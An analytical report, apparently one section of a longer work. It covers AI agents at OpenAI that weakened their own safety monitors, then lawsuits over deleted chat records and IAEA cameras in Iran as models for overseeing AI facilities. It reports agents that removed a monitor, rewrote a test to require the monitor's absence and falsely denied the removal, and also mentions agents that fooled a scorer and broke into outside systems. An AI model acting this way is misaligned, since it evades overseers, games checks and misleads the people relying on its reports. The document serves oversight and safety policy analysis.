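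Three days later, an employee asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy some code for running a model from an existing example, without changing the employee's tools. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent passed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents took that as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced the automated test that checked that the monitor was present with one that required it to be absent.

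The Astra agent reported that the job was done but did not mention the monitor. The employee then asked directly whether the agent had removed it. The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it* quotes part of the answer: "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it."

OpenAI disclosed both incidents on 20 October. It did not rate either as P0, and neither run stopped automatically. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* noted that both models were already available to the public and that no outside website or service was hacked. CNA reported that OpenAI had also seen several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. In those cases, OpenAI was still monitoring the agents but not the software they launched.

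A company can monitor all its Codex traffic and still have unmonitored agents if Codex starts them elsewhere. If nobody had noticed the Astra agent's edit, later work that relied on the copied code could also have gone unmonitored after the run ended, and the new test would have failed if an engineer had restored the monitor.

Average behaviour is a poor measure of the danger from these agents. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement if each bad action does a similar amount of harm, but removing a monitor can do more harm than a single flag reflects, because it hides whatever the agent does next.

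The two incidents also fit two warnings published about four months earlier in the Oxford and SaferAI analysis: that human reviewers tend to rely on an agent's own account of its work, and that an agent's blind spots can end up in the tests meant to catch them. Both agents left the weakened monitoring out of their reports, and one rewrote the test.

### A misread instruction or a habit of avoiding monitors

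OpenAI is considering two explanations. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, so they let a routine coding instruction override it. Or the models may have a specific tendency to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. The company was testing this second possibility, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation".

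The first explanation is plausible because each agent had an instruction that it could interpret too broadly. The stalled monitor was also holding up the Sol agent's work. Coding agents often remove things that get in their way, and a monitor may have seemed like any other piece of code.

On the other hand, both agents knew the right answer. The Sol agent had worked out that safety alerts were exempt from the ban, and the Astra agent had been told explicitly to leave the monitor alone. Both then moved towards less monitoring. Agents that simply misread instructions should sometimes make the opposite mistake and keep an alert they were free to remove. But nobody would report that as an incident, so two published cases can't show which mistake is more common.

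The denial is harder to explain as a misreading. "Enabled" might be read narrowly enough that the monitor did not count as switched on, though OpenAI treats the answer as false. The agent may also have lost track of what it and its subagent had done, but neither explanation makes its report more useful to the employee who asked.

OpenAI plans three kinds of tests. Paired evaluations would presumably give an agent two versions of the same job, where the inconvenient component is a safety monitor in one and something ordinary, like a disk space notice, in the other. If agents remove both equally often, they are probably careless with instructions in general. If they remove the monitor more often, the second explanation becomes more likely. OpenAI will also restart agents from the same point many times to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity as they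 decide.

The first two tests depend on transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. Without it, OpenAI would have known that the alerts were off and the monitor was gone, but probably not that both agents had first considered keeping them.

### Who may change a monitor's settings

Whichever explanation is right, the agents could weaken the monitoring only because they had permission to edit its settings. Engineers normally want an agent to be able to change the code of the program it is working on. If that code includes the monitor's settings, the same permission lets the agent turn the monitor off.

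OpenAI's first remedy was to tighten Auto-Review, the second model that checks risky actions before they happen. The company already required it for all internal Codex use and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. It evidently did not block these two, so OpenAI gave it specific instructions about misalignment monitoring. This should help with similar cases, but it still relies on one model to detect that another has misread an instruction.

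A stronger remedy is to put the settings where the agent can't edit them. When OpenAI introduced Control Room, it put the stop mechanism in the inference engine and gave a good reason: the code for research jobs is scattered and changes often, so critical protections don't belong there. The same reasoning applies to the settings that determine whether a job has a monitor and who receives its alerts. OpenAI now plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically end any work that falls short. Under that plan, an agent could still delete a monitor from the code, but the job would then stop.

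People can have the same conflict of interest as agents. When the monitor of OpenAI's long-running model pauses a session, the user decides whether the alarm was false. She may be the best judge, since she knows what she asked for, but she also wants the job finished. If she keeps dismissing alarms, somebody who doesn't share her deadline should find out.

OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A board committee is too far removed to approve every change to a list of alert recipients, so someone closer to the work has to make the everyday decisions. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers had trouble identifying that person in the companies' published frameworks. They found nobody named as having the power to pause or restrict a model. One named role could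 approve a model for temporary use before an audit was complete, but they found nobody with the power to withdraw it. The companies may well have assigned these responsibilities without publishing them.

Taking control of the settings away from researchers and their agents can also delay their work. The incident on 3 October began with a stalled monitor, which somebody had to be able to fix. If only the security team is allowed to do that, a researcher whose job is stuck on a Saturday has to wait for them. Researchers will accept this more readily if the team answers within minutes, so a company that locks its monitors also has to pay people to look after them at weekends.

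## Lawsuits over deleted records: ChatGPT conversations and Google staff chats

A transcript that helps OpenAI investigate its own agents could also help someone suing OpenAI. A company therefore has a reason to keep fewer records even when its systems are behaving well. Two sets of lawsuits show how this works, one about the public's conversations with ChatGPT and the other about messages between Google employees. Neither concerns the monitoring of agents inside a lab, but the rules on evidence would apply to a lab's transcripts too.

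### How a record becomes evidence

An American company can generally delete its records on whatever schedule it likes until someone sues it or it has good reason to expect a lawsuit. It must then stop routinely deleting anything relevant to the case, which is called a "litigation hold". The invented lab can normally delete transcripts after 30 days. But if it learns on day 20 that its agent has damaged another company's servers, deleting the relevant transcripts on day 30 could amount to destroying evidence.

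In the next stage, discovery, each side must hand over relevant material that the other requests, as long as the burden is proportionate. The judge settles disagreements and can limit who sees the material.

Rule 37(e) of the federal court rules applies when a company loses electronic records that it should have kept and that can't be replaced. If the loss has harmed the other side, a judge can order measures to repair that harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, require a finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. A separate rule covers disobeying a court order and doesn't always require proof of intent.

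### The order to keep deleted conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other news organisations later joined the litigation. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs, which would show how often it reproduced their articles for users.

In January 2025 the plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI keep all these logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order, and the plaintiffs had given her figures suggesting that a significant number of conversations had been deleted. Her two-page *Order* (Wang, 2025) then required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if users had asked for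 the deletion or privacy laws might require it.

OpenAI (2025) asked her the next day to reconsider, arguing that the order would make it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses, schools and governments. Its formal objection in June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (OpenAI, 2025), added that no evidence justified such a sweeping order. District Judge Sidney Stein disagreed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

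If users who infringed copyright deleted their conversations more often than other users did, the surviving logs would make infringement look rarer than it was. This would be true even if there were few infringers, and even though most people who delete a chat about their health or their marriage are presumably not hiding infringement.

Wang had assured OpenAI that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. The duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended that September, after about four months. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

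### The sample of 20 million conversations

The plaintiffs had meanwhile asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the technical burden and offered 20 million, which the plaintiffs accepted as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

Wang instead ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to hand over the whole sample. In a brief later that month, OpenAI (2025) asked Stein to set her order aside. It argued that by the plaintiffs' own account only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might be relevant, and that the rest would be private exchanges with people who had nothing to do with the case.

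Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes this as a defeat for OpenAI's plan to control what the logs would reveal. Conversations that contain no copied articles are still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence (its claim that the law allows this copying without permission) because they show what people use ChatGPT for. The judges thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order gave users enough privacy.

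OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the result "unusable". In March 2026 she also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to prevent the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

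### Did OpenAI keep deleting?

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, including over a million that the parties had already selected for the sample. OpenAI replaced those, along with another 731,402 that it said were affected by a processing error. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI compressed a total of tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions, so that nobody could search them.

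The plaintiffs' other main complaint is about whether OpenAI could search ChatGPT conversations. In May 2025, an OpenAI employee told the court under oath that the company had no way to search a large set of conversations for specific content. According to the plaintiffs, he admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI had already run such searches and had a set of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. Most of his testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders can't check how far it supports their account.

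OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false", the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) reported. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. OpenAI has also accused The New York Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

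The missing conversations matter because OpenAI now relies on the sample. In September, both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI counted only 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That is 1.2 per million. Nobody knows the rate in the roughly 1.7 million conversations that were replaced, but if it was ten times as high, a complete sample would have contained about 43 reproductions. Reproduction would still be rare in that sample, but the count would be nearly twice as high.

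The plaintiffs want Wang to stop OpenAI from using the sample at all. They also want her to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, prevent OpenAI from arguing otherwise, tell the jury about the finding and make OpenAI pay their costs. Wang had said in February that there was an ongoing issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied with her order, but this was not a finding that it had failed to comply.

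*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Stein had not ruled on the September motions by 2 November. As of 25 November, OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, mentioned no decision on penalties. The account is selective, but OpenAI would have had good reason to include a ruling in its favor.

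### Google's disappearing chats

Judges have already ruled on Google's deletions. Its internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. When lawsuits began, Google told the employees concerned to preserve relevant messages but left them to decide which chats were relevant.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, was suing Google over its control of Android apps. In March 2023, Judge James Donato published findings of fact on the chats in that case. He found that Google could have turned chat history on for everyone involved but chose not to, without working out what that would cost. Some employees had moved sensitive discussions into chats they knew would disappear. Donato concluded that Google had intended to keep this evidence out of the litigation.

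Two other judges considered the same practice in antitrust cases brought by the US government.

| Case | What the judge concluded about the chats | Penalty for the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Google (Donato, 2023) | Google intended to deprive its opponents of evidence | Google had to pay legal fees, and jurors could assume that the lost chats were unfavourable to it |
| United States v. Google, on search (Mehta, 2024) | Google failed to preserve chats and went to striking lengths to avoid a paper trail | None |
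| United States v. Google, on advertising technology (Brinkema, 2025) | Google showed "systemic disregard" for the rules on evidence | None at that stage |

Google lost all three cases on whether it had broken competition law, though Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected part of the government's case. The jury in the Epic case did not explain its verdict, so it is unclear how much the instruction about lost chats mattered. Judge Amit Mehta saw no need for a penalty because it would not have changed his decision, and Brinkema reasoned similarly. Both judges warned that the conduct could deserve punishment.

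This approach is understandable, since the judges had to decide whether Google was a monopolist and had enough evidence to do so. But it weakens the deterrent against deleting records. A company that deletes its chats may escape a penalty for doing so if the surviving evidence is enough to find it liable anyway, and if that evidence is weak, its opponents may struggle to show what they lost.

### The incentive to keep less

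A company cannot hand over a conversation it lawfully deleted long before anyone sued. Deleting records is therefore safest when no dispute is in sight, which is also when a lab decides how long to keep its transcripts. The US Supreme Court acknowledged in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information away from others, including the government.

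Keeping more logs also exposes a company to larger requests, and each disclosure can be used to argue for the next. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, Wang pointed to a case in which music publishers obtained 5 million samples from Anthropic. OpenAI replied that those were single prompts with their answers, which reveal less than whole conversations.

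Monitoring adds to a lab's legal exposure because it makes records searchable. A lab that runs a monitor over every transcript will struggle to persuade a judge that searching them is too expensive. OpenAI faces a similar problem because it had built search tools for its own use.

*Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a legal article on Mondaq about a trade secrets case, advises businesses to do sensitive work only with AI tools whose terms promise confidentiality and limited retention. It also advises them to consider AI records when they start a litigation hold.

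But deletion can hurt the company too. OpenAI can use its count of 24 reproductions only because it still has the conversations, and it could lose the right to use that count because it deleted others. After the attack on Hugging Face, the transcripts showed that OpenAI's agents had been trying to fool a scorer. Without those transcripts, OpenAI would have had trouble answering more damaging theories about what its agents were trying to do.

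### Good reasons to delete

Even a company with nothing to hide could reasonably have objected to the May 2025 order, as OpenAI did, because people tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend, and many trusted that the chats they deleted would be erased. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form longer than its purpose requires, but sets no number of days. The regulation also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, except where an organisation needs it for legal claims.

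Employees also have a claim to privacy. A transcript from a coding agent contains everything the employee typed, including her mistakes and perhaps her complaints about her manager. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and then dismissed him. The judges asked whether he had known in advance that his employer might read the messages, how much it had read, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. An AI lab can meet much of this standard by telling staff what it records and using the transcripts to judge the agents instead of the employees.

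The third worry is theft, because a lab that keeps every transcript for years gives thieves more to steal. If an agent uses a password, the transcript may well contain it. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, which included chats and secret keys.

These reasons don't apply equally to all records. Privacy is a strong reason to delete a customer's conversations and a weaker one to delete an employee's coding sessions. It hardly applies to a test like ExploitGym, where agents attack practice software and no member of the public is involved. Users' privacy is therefore a poor reason to delete evaluation transcripts, though a company could still worry about theft.

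### Ways to keep records and limit the harm

A fixed retention period satisfies the GDPR's principle better than keeping everything, and it removes the suspicion that someone deleted an awkward record on purpose. The period has to be long enough, and the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of how long that is.

| Record | Age when the company discovered the problem | Kept 30 days | Kept 90 days | Kept one year |
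|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note on the OpenAI agents' message board | 69 days, counting to the link with Hugging Face | Lost | Available | Available |
| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | 72 days | Lost | Available | Available |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three break-ins | About three months | Lost | Uncertain | Available |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | About seven months | Lost | Lost | Available |

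Keeping records for a year would have been enough for all four problems in the table, but thirty days would have been too short for any of them. Even a year may be too short for some problems, because the table can only include those found while the records still existed. The company also needs a way to quickly exempt records from deletion when a dispute begins, and it must keep those records searchable.

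Restricting access helps protect records from theft and from colleagues who have no need to read them. OpenAI gave the plaintiffs' lawyers its sample under controls meant to stop them copying or printing irrelevant material. A lab could also replace each password in a transcript with its own label, so that an investigator can tell when an agent reused a password without seeing the password itself. The 19 billion redactions show that a company can redact too much.

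Labs also need to restrict who can delete records. In a separate trade secrets case, Apple alleges that an OpenAI employee sent a colleague instructions for destroying evidence (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Blames Apple for iPhone Maker’s Trade Secret Lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. In October a judge called some of Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken" and ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents sooner (Schliep, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*, 2026). If the allegation is true, requiring a second person to approve deletions would have helped only if that person refused.

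Another compromise is to let software read everything and people read only what it flags. This spares most employees and users from having a stranger read their words, although automated reading still counts as processing under the GDPR. It also means that reviewers don't see anything the software fails to flag. OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement for its 20 million conversations, and the court rejected it, partly because the conversations that a search would leave out also mattered. Reviewers can also read a small random sample of unflagged records, as OpenAI does with its internal monitoring. This reduces privacy slightly but gives them a chance to notice what the software misses.

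None of these measures protects a lab from a court order. For that, a lab would need a law limiting how others can use its safety records, like the ones that exist in aviation. Airliners must carry cockpit voice recorders, but US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing the recordings to the public and lets it publish only the relevant parts of a transcript. People suing an airline generally can't obtain the rest unless a judge reviews it privately and decides that a fair trial requires it. They also can't use the board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. The Federal Aviation Administration also promises not to punish an airline or its employees using the routine flight data that airlines collect under its voluntary programme, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

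Retention remained in dispute despite legal protection. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, recorded over the event before anyone saved it. Pilots' unions had resisted longer recordings on privacy grounds. Congress voted that year to require 25 hours.

A similar law for AI labs could protect transcripts from some uses in court, while leaving victims free to prove the same facts from other evidence. It would also need to exclude deliberate wrongdoing, or companies would label embarrassing files as safety records. Brinkema criticised Google for misusing the confidentiality of legal advice in a similar way. Aviation law also requires airlines to carry recorders, which matters as much as protecting the recordings. If labs had the protection without a similar requirement, they would have less to fear from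 their logs but could still choose not to keep them.

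## Cameras: Iran's nuclear sites and proposals for AI facilities

Airlines can't legally remove the recorders from their aircraft at will, but Iran was able to have cameras removed from its nuclear sites. In June 2022, it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, to remove 27 of them. IAEA inspectors took them down within three days, and the agency later concluded that it could never fully reconstruct what had happened while they were gone.

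Some researchers who want outside oversight of AI development look to nuclear inspection as a model. Cameras would be useful in a data centre, but they would reveal less there than at a nuclear site.

### How the IAEA uses cameras and seals

Nuclear inspection starts with a country declaring how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and measure the material to check the declaration. They can't do this every day, so they use seals and cameras to show whether anything has moved since the last check. ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) describes an agreement that gives seals and cameras this supporting role, which lets inspectors concentrate their measurements at a few key points.

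An inspector can put a metal seal on a container or a hatch and return years later to see whether anyone has opened it. The IAEA checked more than 17,000 such seals in 2021, some of them on its own monitoring equipment. A camera's memory compartment also has a seal. According to IranWire, a news site that covers Iran, inspectors record the markings inside the seal beforehand, and the markings change if someone tampers with it.

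The cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than film and are easier to analyse. The IAEA sets the interval between pictures, from one second to ten minutes or more. It uses longer intervals in storage areas where moving anything requires a crane, because the move takes longer than the interval. Some cameras send their data to the agency in real time, while others store it until an inspector visits.

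Together, the counts, seals and pictures give the IAEA an unbroken record of a site, which it calls continuity of knowledge. If there is a gap, the IAEA cannot fully rebuild the record. Suppose an inspector counts 100 cylinders of uranium in March, seals the store and leaves a camera running. If the seal is intact in June and the pictures show nobody entering, she can conclude that there are still 100 cylinders without opening the door.

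If the camera fails in April and someone breaks the seal, the inspector can count the cylinders again. Finding 100 would settle most of her doubts, though she would have to check that they were the same ones. If the building is instead a workshop that makes machine parts, counting the parts on the shelves in June won't tell her how many it made in April and sent elsewhere. A gap in monitoring therefore leaves more uncertainty about production than about stock.

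### Fifteen months of unseen recordings

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It also accepted more monitoring than its basic treaty obligations required, including cameras where it made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later.

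In February 2021 Iran announced that it would stop the extra monitoring. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency might be unable to recover the knowledge it would need to resume its role later, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). He flew to Tehran and agreed a temporary compromise in which the cameras would keep running but their recordings would stay in Iran. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reported that Iran promised to hand over the recordings if it got sanctions relief within three months and to erase them otherwise.

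Iran didn't carry out that threat. The two sides extended the arrangement, and the IAEA continued to service its equipment every three months. By June 2022, more than fifteen months of recordings were still under seal, and the agency had seen none of them.

The IAEA had already lost data after an attack in June 2021 damaged some of its cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj. Karimi and Debre reported in *Iran’s nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras* that Iran later acknowledged removing several cameras from the site, and that its nuclear chief described the removal as a response to other countries' failure to keep the 2015 agreement. The IAEA installed replacements in December, but it could not be sure that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

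| Period | The extra cameras | What the IAEA could see |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Running | The recordings |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Running, with a gap at Karaj | None of the recordings, which were under seal in Iran |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | In storage, though the IAEA installed some cameras again at Isfahan in May 2023 | No recordings, though inspectors still visited the enrichment plants |
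| Since June 2025 | Not known to be running | Almost nothing on the ground except at the Bushehr power plant |

### Three to four weeks to put the cameras back

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran, after Grossi reported that the country had not credibly explained traces of uranium at three undeclared locations. Iran demanded the removal of the extra equipment in response. The Arms Control Association thought the resolution was necessary despite Iran's severe response.

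The IAEA's September 2022 report confirmed that inspectors had removed all 27 cameras that its 9 June report had listed as in place the day before. They also removed two instruments that measured enrichment and the flow of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. About 40 other cameras stayed because Iran's basic safeguards agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*, so the 27 were roughly 40 percent of the total.

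The IAEA gave itself three to four weeks to reinstall the equipment. If it met that deadline and the old recordings remained under seal, it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against them. In The Iran Primer's *Part 3*, Grossi warned that Iran could otherwise build centrifuges and move them to unknown places, and that it would then be "anybody's guess" what state the programme was in.

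Nobody put the cameras back in that time. By September, more than twelve weeks had passed, and the IAEA described what it would need in order to recover. Iran would have to hand over all its records and accept additional inspections, and the agency would have to establish that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all that went well, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had. The IAEA installed cameras again at the centrifuge component workshops in Isfahan in May 2023, according to its quarterly report that month, but Iran did not give it access to their data.

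### What the IAEA could not reconstruct

By May 2025, the IAEA (2025) had gone from calling the loss a challenge to saying that it would not be possible to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, two main centrifuge components, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It attributed this to more than four years without the extra monitoring, and said the removal of the cameras had made the situation worse. The agency's September 2025 report linked the loss more directly to the removal.

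The IAEA could mostly have recovered from the withholding of the recordings, because it could have watched them later, and in June 2022 it still hoped to. But the gap at Karaj had already made a complete record of component production impossible, so removing the cameras was not the only cause of the loss.

Meanwhile, the agency continued to count uranium well. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent, fairly close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. They also knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at the three enrichment plants Iran had then declared, but they could not know how many more Iran had built and put somewhere else.

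Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. The agency then lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium too. In its September report, the agency said it would not be able to restore its knowledge of the centrifuges, but that the loss concerning uranium "urgently needs to be addressed". That wording makes sense if inspectors could still find the uranium and measure it again.

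The old recordings may no longer exist. Inspectors had left the cameras and their data in sealed storage at the monitored sites. The June 2025 attacks hit several of those sites, including the Tehran Research Centre and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan, and the IAEA reported damage to the buildings.

### The position in 2026

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, reported access to only the Bushehr plant. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the 2025 attacks had left 13 of them unaffected, so bomb damage can't fully explain the lack of access. However, the agency had again stopped its inspections when a new war began in February.

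Satellite pictures are a poor substitute for monitoring on site. They showed the IAEA regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. Even with these pictures, as of 13 November 2026 the agency did not know exactly where to find the new enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the 2025 attacks, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

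The IAEA also stated in its November report that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material to non-peaceful uses, which is not a finding that Iran had done so. Grossi said in June that most people thought the highly enriched uranium was still where it had been before the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency's board nevertheless referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

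A future agreement would probably start with a new baseline, an inventory of everything inspectors can find. The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) explained that this can't fully repair the record because some of the gaps have lasted too long. Inspectors would learn what is there now, but they would still have to judge how much might be hidden elsewhere.

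### What a camera could show in a data centre

A camera at a server room door can show who went in and whether someone else followed on the same badge. A camera inside the room can show a person removing a server, connecting an unexpected cable or plugging in a storage drive. One at the loading dock can record crates of chips arriving and leaving.

Camera footage is valuable partly because it is separate from the computer logs. An engineer who can edit the log of a copied file might be unable to change a picture of herself at the machine, if somebody else holds the footage. Someone also has to look at the footage, which was the problem with Uber's in-car camera.

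A camera can't show what the chips are computing. A server training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a network, so footage of OpenAI's servers would probably have shown nothing unusual. Anthropic's misconfigured tests would have been just as hard to spot on camera. Cameras also miss anyone who works remotely, as most data centre users do.

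The IAEA's long intervals wouldn't work well in a server room, because someone can plug in a drive in seconds and without heavy equipment. A camera that takes a picture every second produces 86,400 a day, compared with 144 at ten-minute intervals. Software could sort through the pictures, but somebody would have to decide what counts as suspicious and check what the software flagged.

Large data-centre operators already use cameras. Google, which develops the Gemini models, tells its cloud customers that high-resolution cameras cover its data centres inside and out, and that the footage is available after an incident. Amazon Web Services, which supplies computing power to Anthropic, says it records the entrances to its server rooms. Both companies describe these measures to reassure customers about intruders, and the operator controls the footage. A lab that rents its computers may therefore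 depend on the data-centre operator for camera records.

### Proposals for AI facilities

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The physical attacks range from planting a small device to an armed break-in. Guards, cameras and controlled entrances are natural defences against these. The company would presumably hold any footage itself, so the footage would be more useful for investigating a break-in than for investigating the company.

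The clearest proposal for cameras in AI facilities is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Countries would declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and accept continuous verification there by a new international agency. The agency's technical staff would choose the methods, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to see whether the results match. The agency would presumably also hold the footage, as the IAEA normally does.

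*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, relies on other evidence. Its six layers of verification are security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The paper acknowledges that much of this technology has not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Cameras and seals could still support it by showing whether anyone had tampered with the devices. The cameras would then have much the same role as in Iran, where they ran alongside an instrument that measured enrichment directly.

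Inspectors could also examine the chips themselves. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, and that inspectors check a random sample of chips against the developer's records. If one percent of the chips in a data centre had done forbidden work, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips to sample from.

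Regulators can't see anything like this inside AI companies today. They can't reliably determine which systems a company uses internally, let alone what those systems are doing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts AI companies with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

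Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a network to another country. Inspectors who find an unbroken seal on the original server therefore learn very little about how many copies exist or who is running them.

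Chips are a better match. Training the strongest models takes many thousands of them and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can count them. They are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are equipment rather than material. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran made its own, whereas a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced AI chips. After a gap in the footage, inspectors could compare the chips in a data centre with the manufacturers' sales records. The IAEA had no such outside record of what Iran's workshops produced.

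Counting the chips again would not reveal what they had computed during the gap in camera coverage. Inspectors would need logs from the machines or from attached devices to find that out. If the logs survived, a few days without cameras might do little harm.

The acceptable length of a gap in monitoring also differs. The IAEA could accept three to four weeks because centrifuges are slow to build. The longest of the runs in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations took about 34 hours. A gap of a few weeks might be acceptable for tracking the construction of a data centre but far too long for tracking what agents do inside one.

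The comparison between Iran's nuclear sites and AI facilities is strongest on the question of consent. The IAEA owned its cameras and had sealed them against tampering, but its own inspectors still had to remove them when Iran insisted. A lab or government that invites outside cameras could also demand their removal during a dispute, when the footage would matter most. Because the cameras belonged to the IAEA, the world learned of their removal almost immediately, and the agency could state the date and the number removed. Outsiders may never find out if a lab switches off its own cameras.

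### Espionage and staff privacy

People under inspection may suspect the inspectors of spying. In November 2026 the US State Department offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran complained that this might tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Military action twice followed IAEA findings, but that doesn't show that inspectors passed on anything secret.

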